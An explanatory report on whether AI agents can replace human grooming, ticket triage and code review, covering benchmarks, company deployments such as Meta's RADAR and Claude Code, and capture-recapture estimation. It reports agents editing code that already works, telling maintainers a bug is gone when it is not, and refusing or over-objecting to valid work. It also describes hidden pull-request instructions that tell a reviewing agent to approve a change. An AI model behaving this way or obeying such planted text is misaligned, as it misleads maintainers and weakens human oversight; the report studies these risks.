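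The last two instructions differ mainly in one sentence, which tells the agent to make no changes if the problem no longer occurs. That sentence seems to matter more than the checking. When told to reproduce the problem and then fix it, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in about 80 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 66 percent. It apparently edited code it had just found to be correct in at least 14 percent of runs. This figure is rough because another language model labelled the runs and sometimes disagreed with people.

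Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect. Both models did worse without the project's change history and a working installation, but the fourth instruction still helped. That instruction also didn't reduce the share of ordinary bugs the models fixed.

The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm the needless edits would do. Nearly half of the runs in which Sonnet failed to abstain included a change that didn't affect the program's behavior. Someone still has to review such changes, and a team that receives many of them may start to read all of the agent's work less carefully.

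### Bugs that are only partly fixed

Telling agents that they may do nothing makes them more likely to leave a real bug unfixed. In a second test, the researchers took 150 tasks and applied an incorrect or incomplete fix written by a weaker model, which the agents should have noticed and repaired. Given only the ticket, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 71 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 77 percent. With the fourth instruction, these figures rose to 81 and 94 percent.

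Sonnet therefore left the code unchanged about as often when the bug remained as when it was gone, with either instruction. The fourth instruction seems to have made both models less likely to edit but no better at recognizing when an edit was necessary. This comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the partly fixed tasks were harder. Sonnet could solve only 27 percent of them even without the faulty fix, compared with 72 percent of the full set.

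The instruction prevented few repairs. Sonnet fixed 9 percent of the partly fixed bugs without it and 6 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The more serious risk is that the agent may tell a maintainer that a bug is gone when it isn't, and the maintainer may close the ticket. The tracker would then show an ordinary rejection, as with human triage.

### Other evidence of needless edits

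Mehta ran a similar test on ten already fixed tasks, with five runs per task for each model. All four models submitted needless changes in 60 to 90 percent of runs. These rates are worse than those in FixedBench, but Mehta counted any submitted change as a failure, while FixedBench excludes new tests and documentation. In 69 percent of the FixedBench runs where Sonnet correctly left the program alone, it added a test, which Mehta would have counted as a failure. Ten tasks is also a very small sample, and repeating each one adds little if an agent tends to make the same decision every time.

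Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either test with newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), in which a simulated user complained about code that already worked. Standard agents edited the code after more than half of these mistaken complaints. When agents first had to record which claims about the code they had tested, needless edits fell by 38 to 60 percent. One model, 3.8 Flash, also completed 70 percent of its tasks, up from 55 percent.

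In the same experiment, simply telling agents to stand firm caused much the same problem as in FixedBench. Under these instructions, an agent ignored 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports about unfinished code. The agent that recorded its tested claims tried to fix the bug in all 11 such reports. The sample is small, but the result suggests that agents can avoid the trade-off if they check each claim separately instead of following a general rule to act or hold back.

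### Agents that triage tickets

Tests of agents as triagers ask directly for a verdict on each ticket. Siavash and colleagues tested ten models in TianoForge on 75 bug reports. For each triage decision, the best model's accuracy can be compared with what a simple rule would achieve:

| Decision | Reports | Best accuracy | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report valid? | 75 | 94.7% | 94.7% (accept everything) |
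| How urgent is it? | 75 | 67.1% | 42.7% (call everything medium) |
| Who should handle it? | 37 | 97.3% | Not reported |

The accuracy score on validity is misleading because only four of the 75 reports were invalid. The best configuration caught one of them and wrongly rejected one valid report, so it had the same accuracy as a system that accepts every report.

Its catch rate of 25 percent may even be too high. The researchers found three of the four invalid reports only by checking reports that a model had flagged, so any others that no model flagged are missing from the answer key. The key may also be missing duplicates for the same reason. Every model found one of the two known pairs.

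The result for assignment is much better, but it may not transfer to other projects. The instructions included rules about which developer handles which kind of problem in particular parts of the code, and the model chose from a fixed list of people. A choice also counted as correct only if it matched the first person to receive the report, and first assignments are often wrong or provisional.

A larger study gives stronger evidence that agents can recognise invalid reports. *IssueLighter* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 520 reports from three Python projects, of which 257 were invalid. Its agent identifies each report's type, considers the usual reasons for rejecting that type, and runs commands to check the report's claim. It judged 96.2 percent of the reports correctly, whereas accepting every report would have been correct for 51 percent.

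This is close to a measure of retention, because a report counted as invalid if the maintainers hadn't accepted its main claim. Even if all of the agent's roughly 20 mistakes were invalid reports that it accepted, it would have caught about 92 percent of the reports the maintainers had rejected.

The figure may well be lower elsewhere. The researchers derived their list of reasons from the invalid reports in the same dataset, so the agent's criteria fitted its test unusually well. The researchers also left out duplicates and reports that had received no response. However, some of the agent's apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. In four cases, the researchers used its arguments to challenge the maintainers' decisions, and the maintainers agreed each time.

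The agent may have succeeded largely because it could run commands. Models that only classify reports have done worse on other datasets. The best method in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) was right 83 percent of the time, and deciding whether a report described a real bug was less reliable than deciding where the problem originated. When Gön and colleagues asked models why a report was invalid, the models had the most trouble recognising that a newer version had already fixed the problem. They scored between 0 and 0.29 on that category, where 1 is perfect. A model can't usually tell from a report's text whether a bug still exists, but an agent can run the current version to check.

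### Asking a client before writing code

Grooming requires a different skill, noticing what a request leaves out and asking about it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of this so far. It has 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000.

A task has three stages:

1. The agent reads an incomplete request and any supplied files, then questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. The client is a language model that has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks.
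2. One copy of the agent builds the software without further help. It passes only if the result satisfies every acceptance test.
3. Another copy answers about five questions on what the client wants. A correct answer earns a full point and a partly correct one half a point.

Separate copies do the last two stages, so the questions can't give the builder hints. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of nine models, with 87.5 percent for understanding and 67 percent for delivery. The delivery score is lower partly because a single mistake fails the whole task. Astra met 88.5 percent of the individual requirements.

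To find out how much the conversation helped, the researchers also ran two of the cheaper models with no client and with the complete requirements:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: understanding | GPT-5.6 Luna: delivery | GLM-5.3 Flash: understanding | GLM-5.3 Flash: delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request | 41.4% | 6% | 35.1% | 5% |
| Incomplete request and a client to ask | 71.8% | 49% | 73.2% | 39% |
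| Complete requirements | 93.1% | 75% | 96.2% | 71% |

Asking questions made a very large difference, but these agents stopped asking too early. Luna would have delivered 26 more of the 100 projects if it had started with everything the client knew. It could have asked for much of this information, since questions were unlimited.

The 6 percent probably exaggerates how badly an agent would do if it asked nothing. The acceptance tests require particular input formats and error codes, which the agent has to learn from the client. A real client may not care which error code the software returns, as long as it works.

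The researchers also tracked what share of the initially hidden requirements the client had fully explained by the time each agent stopped asking questions. The average was between 34 and 54 percent, depending on the model. Of all the measures in these tests, this is the closest to a catch rate for omissions, but it is strict because it excludes requirements that the client explained only in part and those that the agent worked out from the files. No human freelancers did the same tasks, so we can't tell whether a person would have uncovered more.

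One result supports keeping clarification as a separate step. When Luna could ask questions throughout the project instead of only at the start, its delivery score fell from 49 to 26 percent, and Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have started coding too soon and asked fewer questions, which would fit their lower scores for understanding. Stronger models might be better at asking questions while they code.

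### Whether agents ask without being told to

SWE-Clar shows how well agents ask questions when told to. In a real pipeline, an agent also has to notice that it needs to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with vague versions of the 500 tickets in SWE-bench Verified. A language model shortened each ticket, removing details such as error messages, and a second model played a user who had the original.

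None of the six models asked questions unless instructed to. When questions were compulsory, success rose by up to 74 percent compared with the vague ticket alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full tickets.

When the models could choose whether to ask, most were poor at telling vague tickets from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent. These accuracies may be too high for real tickets, because the shortened tickets generally lacked more technical detail than tickets people had written vaguely. But the models are old, and newer ones may be better at noticing gaps.

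Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that results often stopped improving, or got worse, as agents asked more questions. They trained a small model to ask only questions that were likely to matter and that a user could answer. Its questions led to about as many successful fixes as GPT-5's, but it asked an average of 3.0 per ticket instead of 5.1. A team that judges an agent by how many questions it asks could therefore spend longer in meetings without getting better requirements.

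An agent can fill some gaps in a ticket by reading the existing code instead of asking a question. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied 163 tasks in which the agent had nobody to ask. One ticket describes a bug in which a program removes spaces when it imports tab-separated files. It doesn't mention that imports of comma-separated files must keep working as they do now, though a careful developer would probably leave them unchanged.

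Three coding agents, each paired with six models, completed an average of 31.5 percent of the tasks. Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure, accounting for failures in 24.5 to 46 percent of all runs, depending on the agent and model. These figures may overstate the problem because the researchers attributed each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If an agent missed a requirement and also wrote faulty code, they counted only the missed requirement.

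The researchers also worked out the hidden requirements partly from the finished change and the discussion around it. Some of these requirements may have been decisions the developers made along the way, which no agent could have found in the old code. The right response would have been to ask about them, but the benchmark doesn't let agents ask questions.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

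When these tests give the agent someone to ask, it is a simulated user or client who has the original ticket or the complete requirements. But in a grooming meeting, the team sometimes discovers that nobody knows the answer. A developer at the online shop might ask whether a customer's outside accountant should be able to download orders. If the product owner has never considered it, the meeting is useful because it leads someone to call the customer before anyone writes code.

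In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Where clients had changed their minds, SWE-Clar used the final version of the requirement. The simulated client can therefore answer questions at the start that the real client may not have settled until much later.

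The simulated client's answers are also unusually reliable. A second copy of the same model checked every reply before the agent saw it and asked for changes to 561 of 4,418. About 300 of those first drafts contained errors, most of which the client then corrected. Real clients also make mistakes, and part of a developer's job is to notice when an answer conflicts with what the client said earlier.

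In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user can reply that it doesn't have the information. The test also measures how well models notice vague tickets and examines what they ask, but a ticket counts as resolved only if the agent's code works. On that measure, an agent that guesses correctly scores higher than one that stops and says somebody needs to make a decision, even if stopping would be the better choice in a company.

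These tests also can't show whether an agent would recognise that a feature should not be built. Each SWE-Clar project had at least eight payment milestones, so the client clearly wanted the software. An agent that built nothing because it had correctly advised the client against building would fail the task.

IssueLighter comes closest to testing this judgement, because its invalid reports include requests that maintainers rejected as outside the project's scope. However, 97 of the 257 invalid reports were misunderstandings of the software or its documentation, so an agent could score well overall while doing worse on questions of scope. Telling a product owner that a planned feature isn't worth building is also harder than rejecting a stranger's request to an open-source project, because the agent would need to know what the customer is trying to achieve and what else the team could do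 with the time.

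## What happened where companies reduced human review

Several companies now merge many of their code changes without human review, and they report few incidents or reverts (changes that developers later undo). However, they mostly removed human review from changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of whether agents catch the defects that reviewers used to catch.

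### How Meta decides which changes can skip review

The largest deployment with published results is Meta's Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (RADAR), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the changes people submitted more than doubled in size, and reviewers got to a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

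Most changes have to pass four stages to merge without a person:

1. RADAR checks who or what wrote the change and which code it affects. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under financial reporting law, and anything that requires an additional review.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and RADAR compares the score with a limit.
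3. A language model reads the code and looks for risks such as logic errors and security flaws. It can approve the change only if it finds none and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. Automatic checks, such as tests, have to give acceptable results.

The rules for the first two stages depend on the author:

| Author | Main conditions | Changes eligible by risk score |
|---|---|---|
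| A program that applies a fixed rule | Engineers have approved the program | All |
| A program that uses a language model | Engineers have approved its configuration | Usually the safest 20% |
| Meta's coding agent RACER, following a standard set of instructions | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts or rejections, a daily cap | The safest 20%, or 50% for trusted instructions |
| An employee | An eligible role and a team on call for problems | The safest 5% by default |

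Changes made by programs that apply a fixed rule also skip the language model's review. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one part effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's review.

Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before they merge, so a person can still reject them. An employee whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it doesn't need the later review.

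RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth.

### Why low-risk changes make the figures look good

These differences are far too large to be chance, but RADAR selects changes that would have caused fewer incidents even with human review. Suppose low-risk changes cause 1 incident per 100,000 changes when people review them, and other changes cause 100 per 100,000. If the company stops reviewing the low-risk changes and their rate rises to 2, it can truthfully report that their incident rate is a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, even though it has doubled.

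The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. In an example from Adams and colleagues, one setting flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of changes contain only 40 percent of the incident-causing ones, so their incident rate is about 7 percent of the flagged group's, even with no change in how either group is reviewed. RADAR also applies several other filters.

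Selection may also explain why incidents fell so much further below the comparison group than reverts did. Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, so it should be better at screening out incidents than reverts.

The rule about 60 incident-free days adds another bias. If a set of RACER instructions causes an incident, RADAR stops merging its changes and sends them to human reviewers. Later problems from the same instructions then count against the human-reviewed group.

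The paper also calculates the revert and incident rates as shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge, so they may understate the rates for merged changes. If every revert came from a merged change, the revert rate for those changes would be about 54 percent of the rate for other changes, not a third. By the same calculation, the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

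The most relevant evidence is in an unclearly worded footnote, which seems to mean that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Defects usually look easier to spot in hindsight, which makes this finding more persuasive. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and the experts didn't consider defects that never caused one. Even if the experts were right, RADAR could have let through many smaller bugs and much badly structured code that reviewers would have stopped.

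### What the before-and-after comparisons add

Meta also relaxed its risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Changes between those two limits had needed a human reviewer before and could skip one afterwards, so comparing their incident rates in the two periods could have been a good test of what reviewers catch.

Adams and colleagues don't compare results from before and after the limit changed. They report that RADAR approved 60 percent of eligible changes after the limit changed, but give no earlier figure. Their revert and incident ratios combine all 535,000 changes, so the ratios can't show whether safety got worse when the limit changed. They write that wider approval "has not been associated with safety degradation", which is more than these figures can support.

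The paper also uses a difference-in-differences analysis, but only for speed. This method compares how two groups change over the same period in order to remove trends that affect both. The median time in review was 35 percent lower with RADAR than with human reviewers. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submission to closing. A duration cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

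None of this shows that RADAR is unsafe. Meta probably removed human review from the changes where it was least useful, and the researchers acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned. They list the rate at which defects escape as future work.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than Meta in one respect, by aiming to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, in which case there is no handoff.

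According to Wang, a typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the work that led to it.
2. After the author opens a pull request, required automatic tests run again. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
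5. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always require a person.
6. The checks run once more with the change applied to the latest version of the product.
7. Anthropic's employees try the new version before a gradual public release. The team can quickly switch off a faulty feature or undo the change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, because a team that had stopped catching obvious mistakes would probably have had to revert a larger share. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40 percent, there were 20 percent more reverts.

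The team changed several things besides the amount of human review. It moved most checking to before the pull request, so authors and agents had already fixed many mistakes by the time the count began. It also invested heavily in ways to undo mistakes quickly. Claude's code may have improved over the summer, and a larger share of the changes may have been small and simple. Any of these could have lowered the revert rate even if defects that human reviewers used to catch now get through.

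The human review that the agents replaced may not have been very thorough either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16 percent of the company's pull requests got substantive comments before it introduced review agents, compared with 54 percent afterward. Many of the 84 percent that got no substantive comments before the change may not have needed any.

### What a revert rate cannot show

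A team reverts a change when undoing it is the easiest way to deal with a problem. If the Claude Code team switches off a faulty feature or writes a correction instead, there may be no revert. Agents make corrections easier to write, so teams that use agents may revert less often even if their code has just as many bugs.

Timing can also distort the comparison. People had more time to find problems in June's changes than in September's, unless the team followed each change for the same number of days.

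Many of the defects that reviewers catch would never lead to a revert, so the revert rate doesn't count them. Nobody reverts a working feature because some of its code is duplicated, and the online shop's developers would probably fix the unguarded download without removing it.

The Claude Code team also tracks its incident rate, but that measure has much the same gap. A company can learn from reverts and incidents that something has gone badly wrong, but not what share of the errors its reviewers used to catch is still being caught.

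Anthropic also describes some drawbacks of automated review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewing agent spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team also says nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. That could make it harder for people to step in when the agents fail.

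Another criticism is that Claude does all the reviewing. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The figures don't include a second review by Claude, so they don't show whether finding these bugs required a different model. Another review by Claude might have found many of them, since combining three reviews from different models did no better in CRBugBench than combining three from the same model. The 51 changes may also have been unusually risky.

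### Other teams that let agents approve changes

The web hosting company Vercel let an agent approve changes in a codebase that had required human approval for every pull request. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. A classifier selects the changes that need human review. It marked 93 percent of changes affecting data integrity and 92 percent of security changes as high-risk, so about one in 13 of these could have gone through as ordinary changes.

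Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that agents at the messaging company Customer.io approved 500 pull requests without a production incident, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. The company sent riskier changes to people, so this is another selected group, and a small one. Even if 1 in 170 such changes caused an incident, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 500.

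Meta has since taken the idea behind RADAR to PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported on GreenLight, an AI reviewer that can approve pull requests by the project's own maintainers. GreenLight appears to be the system that PyTorch (2026) planned in May under the name RADAR. The plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. Its stated aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

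RADAR excludes open-source code, so its results are a weak guide to how GreenLight will do. GreenLight's results will also be hard to compare with those for other pull requests, because maintainers know the code better than most contributors and their changes would probably have fewer defects whoever reviewed them.

Too many objections can be as much of a problem as too few. In October, PyTorch developer Yang (2026) wrote in *AI Agents* that Claude was "overly aggressive" as a reviewer. Yang had to explain to it how to decide whether a problem should block a change, for example when the fault was already in the code or might never occur in practice. An agent that can approve changes needs this judgement even more than one that only comments, because each unnecessary objection sends a change back to a person.

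More companies can now try this without building their own system. Since September, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot approve pull requests, though the option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Anthropic launched a set of review agents, Claude Ship, in November (Smith, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, 2026). Anthropic's guidance for customers, *AI in the PR review loop*, is more cautious than the Claude Code team's own practice. Under that guidance, an agent's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a person responsible for the code still has to approve it.

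### What happened when a company kept its reviewers

*Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) studied a company that added an AI reviewer without removing people. It examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which had an automated review. Developers resolved 74 percent of the AI's comments, and most of those surveyed thought the code had improved slightly. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

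The trend differed between projects, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. Still, reading and answering extra comments takes time. Meta, Vercel and Customer.io probably saved time mostly by no longer waiting for a person. A company that wants both people and agents to catch defects may have to accept slower merges.

The 74 percent is a share of comments, not a catch rate, and it doesn't show whether human reviewers would have raised the same points. Unlike the other deployments, though, this one still had human reviewers, so the company could have compared their findings with the AI's.

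### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, but it presents no new experiment. Its main point is that having people review code written by agents is unworkable because the company pays for a check that catches few mistakes. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle mistake, and a busy reviewer will tend to approve the change because it looks right and passes its tests.

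*A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers approved 36.8 percent of pull requests, up from 30.1 percent, as they saw more AI-written changes. They also left 22 percent fewer comments, while waiting times more than tripled. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the code could also have improved. To distinguish between these explanations, the study would need to count the defects that got through review.

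The shortage of review capacity is easier to establish. *The End of Code Review* cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) discusses a paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that uses data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff says the paper supports the view that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it.

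The case that agents can take over is weaker. *The End of Code Review* relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best agents went from solving under 2 percent of tasks to more than 70 percent in about two years. But SWE-bench gives agents a known problem to fix, so it doesn't measure whether they notice unknown ones. CRBugBench offers better support because the best agent tested on it found 64 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

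The paper also calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning that the same change always gets the same review. But in SWR-Bench, repeated reviews by the same model found different problems.

### The argument for keeping people on consequential changes

The same CRBugBench results provide the best evidence for keeping human reviewers, because the top agent missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. A company might accept this on an internal tool, where the additional bugs the agent caught would more than outweigh the ones it missed. In code that handles payments or access to private data, one missed bug can do more harm than catching many others prevents, so the company could use both the agent and human reviewers there.

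Agents are also open to an attack that doesn't work on people. Someone who submits a pull request can hide instructions in it that tell the reviewing agent to approve the change. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that there is no complete defence. This matters most for projects that accept code from strangers, which may be one reason PyTorch limits automatic approval to its maintainers.

Human review is not always enough for dangerous code. The rustc-dev-guide, which covers the compiler for the Rust programming language, suggests that reviewers shouldn't allow AI-written code in parts "where wrong code does not look wrong". A reviewer may well miss a mistake that is so hard to see, so the guidance restricts who writes the code as well as who checks it.

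The two sides disagree less than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. The paper recommends keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible, and changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't seen. The last exception could be very large, since so many requests leave out requirements.

None of the companies above removed people from their riskiest changes, so their results can't show what would happen if they did. In practice, people mostly disagree about how many changes count as consequential, and companies often use a classifier to decide. In Adams and colleagues' example, the risk score fails to flag 40 percent of the changes that cause incidents. If a company kept human reviewers only for flagged changes, nobody would review that 40 percent.

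A classifier could easily rate the online shop's download button as low-risk, because it is a small change that adds a link and a spreadsheet, and the ticket doesn't mention private data. No reviewer would then ask who should be able to see the orders.

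## How to test whether an agent pipeline keeps the catches

A team can test agents on errors its own people have caught, and so answer much of what public benchmarks and company reports leave open. Suppose the online shop's developers merge about 50 changes a week and want agents to take over grooming, triage and review. The shop and its numbers are imaginary, but a real team could follow the same steps.

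### Step 1: Record what people catch

For six weeks, people keep doing all three jobs and log each catch as it happens. They note the handoff, the kind of error, its severity, and whether a later check would have found it. They also save the ticket or code as it stood just before the catch, because the agents will need that version.

Catches in grooming and triage take extra effort to record. Someone has to save the text of each ticket before the grooming meeting and note afterwards which edits corrected an error and which only added detail. When a triager rejects a ticket, a second person has to confirm that it needed no work. Otherwise the agents could lose credit for accepting a real bug that the triager rejected by mistake.

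To test whether a later check would have found an error in code, the team can restore the version the reviewer saw and run all the later tests on it. The team can't do this for a missing requirement, so two people separately judge whether a later check would have found it and mark the cases they disagree on as doubtful.

People may look harder when they know someone is counting their catches, or log trivial points to seem thorough. The team can check for this by comparing the numbers of review comments and rejected tickets with those from earlier months. The team may also see very few severe catches in six weeks. It can add older ones if it still has the original ticket or code, but it should score them separately because it chose them for their severity.

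The shop ends up with 300 catches, after leaving out anything that a formatter or style checker would find.

### Step 2: Replay the cases through the agents

The agents now receive each case as the person first saw it. The code review cases can follow the method used for CRBugBench. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes how its researchers deleted later project history, restricted internet access and checked the agents' logs for cheating. For grooming, the agent reads the saved ticket and lists its questions, and a person with notes from the meeting decides whether any of the questions would have exposed the error.

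Answers can leak to the agent through company records such as the corrected ticket, the reviewer's comment, a test someone wrote after the fix, or an internal wiki page about the problem. They can also leak indirectly if the team rewrites the agents' instructions until the agents do well on these 300 cases. The score will then reflect how well the instructions fit those cases rather than how well the agents will do on future work. The team should adjust the agents on older cases and save the 300 for the test.

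The shop's agents recover 240 of the 300 catches:

| What people caught | Catches | Recovered | Retention rate | Lost, and no later check would find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rules in requirements | 25 | 5 | 20% | 17 |
| Unclear or contradictory requirements | 35 | 30 | 86% | 1 |
| Tickets that needed no work | 100 | 94 | 94% | 4 |
| Tickets with the wrong team or urgency | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0 |
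| Functional defects in code | 60 | 40 | 67% | 8 |
| Evolvability defects in code | 40 | 35 | 88% | 5 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 80% | 35 |

The retention rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 84 percent. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the catches as independent, and several may come from the same ticket or pull request.

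The agents do much worse than their average on missing rules, such as who may download a company's orders. These make up only 8 percent of the catches, so the overall recovery rate would still be 78 percent if the agents had recovered none of them. But they account for 17 of the 35 unique catches the shop would lose. With only 25 cases, the interval for the recovery rate in this category is wide, from about 9 to 39 percent, but it leaves little doubt that there is a problem.

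Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reviews of agent instruction files. Missing content accounted for 24.6 percent of human concerns but 5.4 percent of AI reviewers' comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8 percent of human concerns and 19.0 percent of AI comments. A team that only counted comments could easily overlook this difference.

A second person wouldn't repeat every catch, so the shop needs a human comparison too. It gives 60 of the cases, including all 25 missing rules, to colleagues who haven't seen them. The colleagues recover 20 of the 25 missing rules and 30 of the other 35 catches, or 86 percent. The agents recovered 85 percent of the catches in the other categories, so they seem about as good as a second person on those and much worse at noticing missing rules.

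### Who marks the answers

Many researchers use a language model to decide whether an agent's finding matches the person's. Models seem fairly reliable when they only have to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same bug. Paina and colleagues checked their judge model on 67 known matches, and it found 65 or 66 each time and wrongly matched at most one other pair.

Models can be much less reliable at deciding whether a reported bug is real. Paina and colleagues also had a model audit the bugs in their answer key, and a person independently checked 100 of them. The model rejected 17 and the person rejected 12, but both rejected only 6 of the same bugs, which is barely better than chance. A more elaborate prompt may not help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research by Jin and Chen in which models more often misjudged whether code met its written requirements with more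 complex prompts.

The shop could use a model for the matching and have people check all 60 apparent misses and a sample of the apparent matches. People should also judge whether any additional findings are real. Some disagreement will remain. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a model's judgments agreed with the majority of three experts on 72 percent of comments, but the experts often disagreed with one another too.

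The team should also use the same judge whenever it compares two agents. Of the judges in *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.4 gave all nine review systems their highest usefulness scores, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave all nine their lowest. If a team changed the judge and the agent together, it might think the new agent was better when the new judge just gave higher scores.

### Step 3: Estimate what both miss

The retention rate leaves out errors that people missed. To estimate how many there are, the shop can apply capture-recapture to the functional defects in its code. People found 60 of these. The agents found 70 that people have confirmed as real, and 40 are on both lists.

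The agents found 40 of the 60 defects that people found, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the defects, their 70 must be two-thirds of the total:

60 × 70 ÷ 40 = 105

People and agents together found 90 different defects (60 + 70 − 40) out of an estimated 105, so about 15 escaped both. The standard formula, which adds a small correction, also gives a total of about 105.

The estimate is too low if people and agents miss the same kinds of defects. Suppose the code has another 35 defects that nobody could recognise without calling the customer. Neither people nor agents find any of them, so the three counts stay the same and the formula still gives 105. The true total is 140, and 50 defects escaped instead of the estimated 15.

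Defects that are merely hard for both cause a milder version of the same error. The shop can reduce it by estimating easy and hard defects separately:

| Functional defects | People found | Agents found | Both found | Estimated total | Estimated escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the changed lines | 40 | 50 | 34 | 59 | 3 |
| Need information from elsewhere | 20 | 20 | 6 | 62 | 28 |
| Added together | 60 | 70 | 40 | 121 | 31 |

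The number of escapes has doubled without anyone finding a new defect, and most of the escapes need information from elsewhere. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they improved its estimates with a filter based on experience.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) used simulations to show how large the error can be. Each simulated document had 30 defects. When each inspector had a 72 percent chance of finding each defect, the typical estimate was correct. When each inspector had only an 8 percent chance of finding each defect in a third of the set, the typical estimate was 27 percent too low. It was 53 percent too low when two-thirds of the defects were that hard to find.

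*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found that defect estimates for real requirements documents inspected by NASA professionals were also usually too low. The best model allowed some defects to be harder to find than others. With four or five inspectors, enough for a usable estimate, it still had a typical error of 5 to 16 percent. But four agents wouldn't be a good substitute for four people, because agents tend to find the same bugs.

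Suppose the shop ran two agents that each found 70 defects, with 63 in common. The formula would give a total of about 78, although people and agents have already found 90. Using one list from people and one from agents should work better, but both may still miss some of the same defects. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors by clinicians and language models, notes that mammogram lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

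The estimate can also be too high. If people and agents look for different things, their lists will overlap little even when they have found nearly everything between them. False alarms also raise the estimate, because a defect that doesn't exist can't be on both lists. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* compared such estimates with a known total and found that when 82 percent of one list's entries were correct, the estimate was 1.22 times the true total. If 7 of the agents' 70 findings were false alarms, the shop should have used 63, which gives an estimate of about 95 defects.

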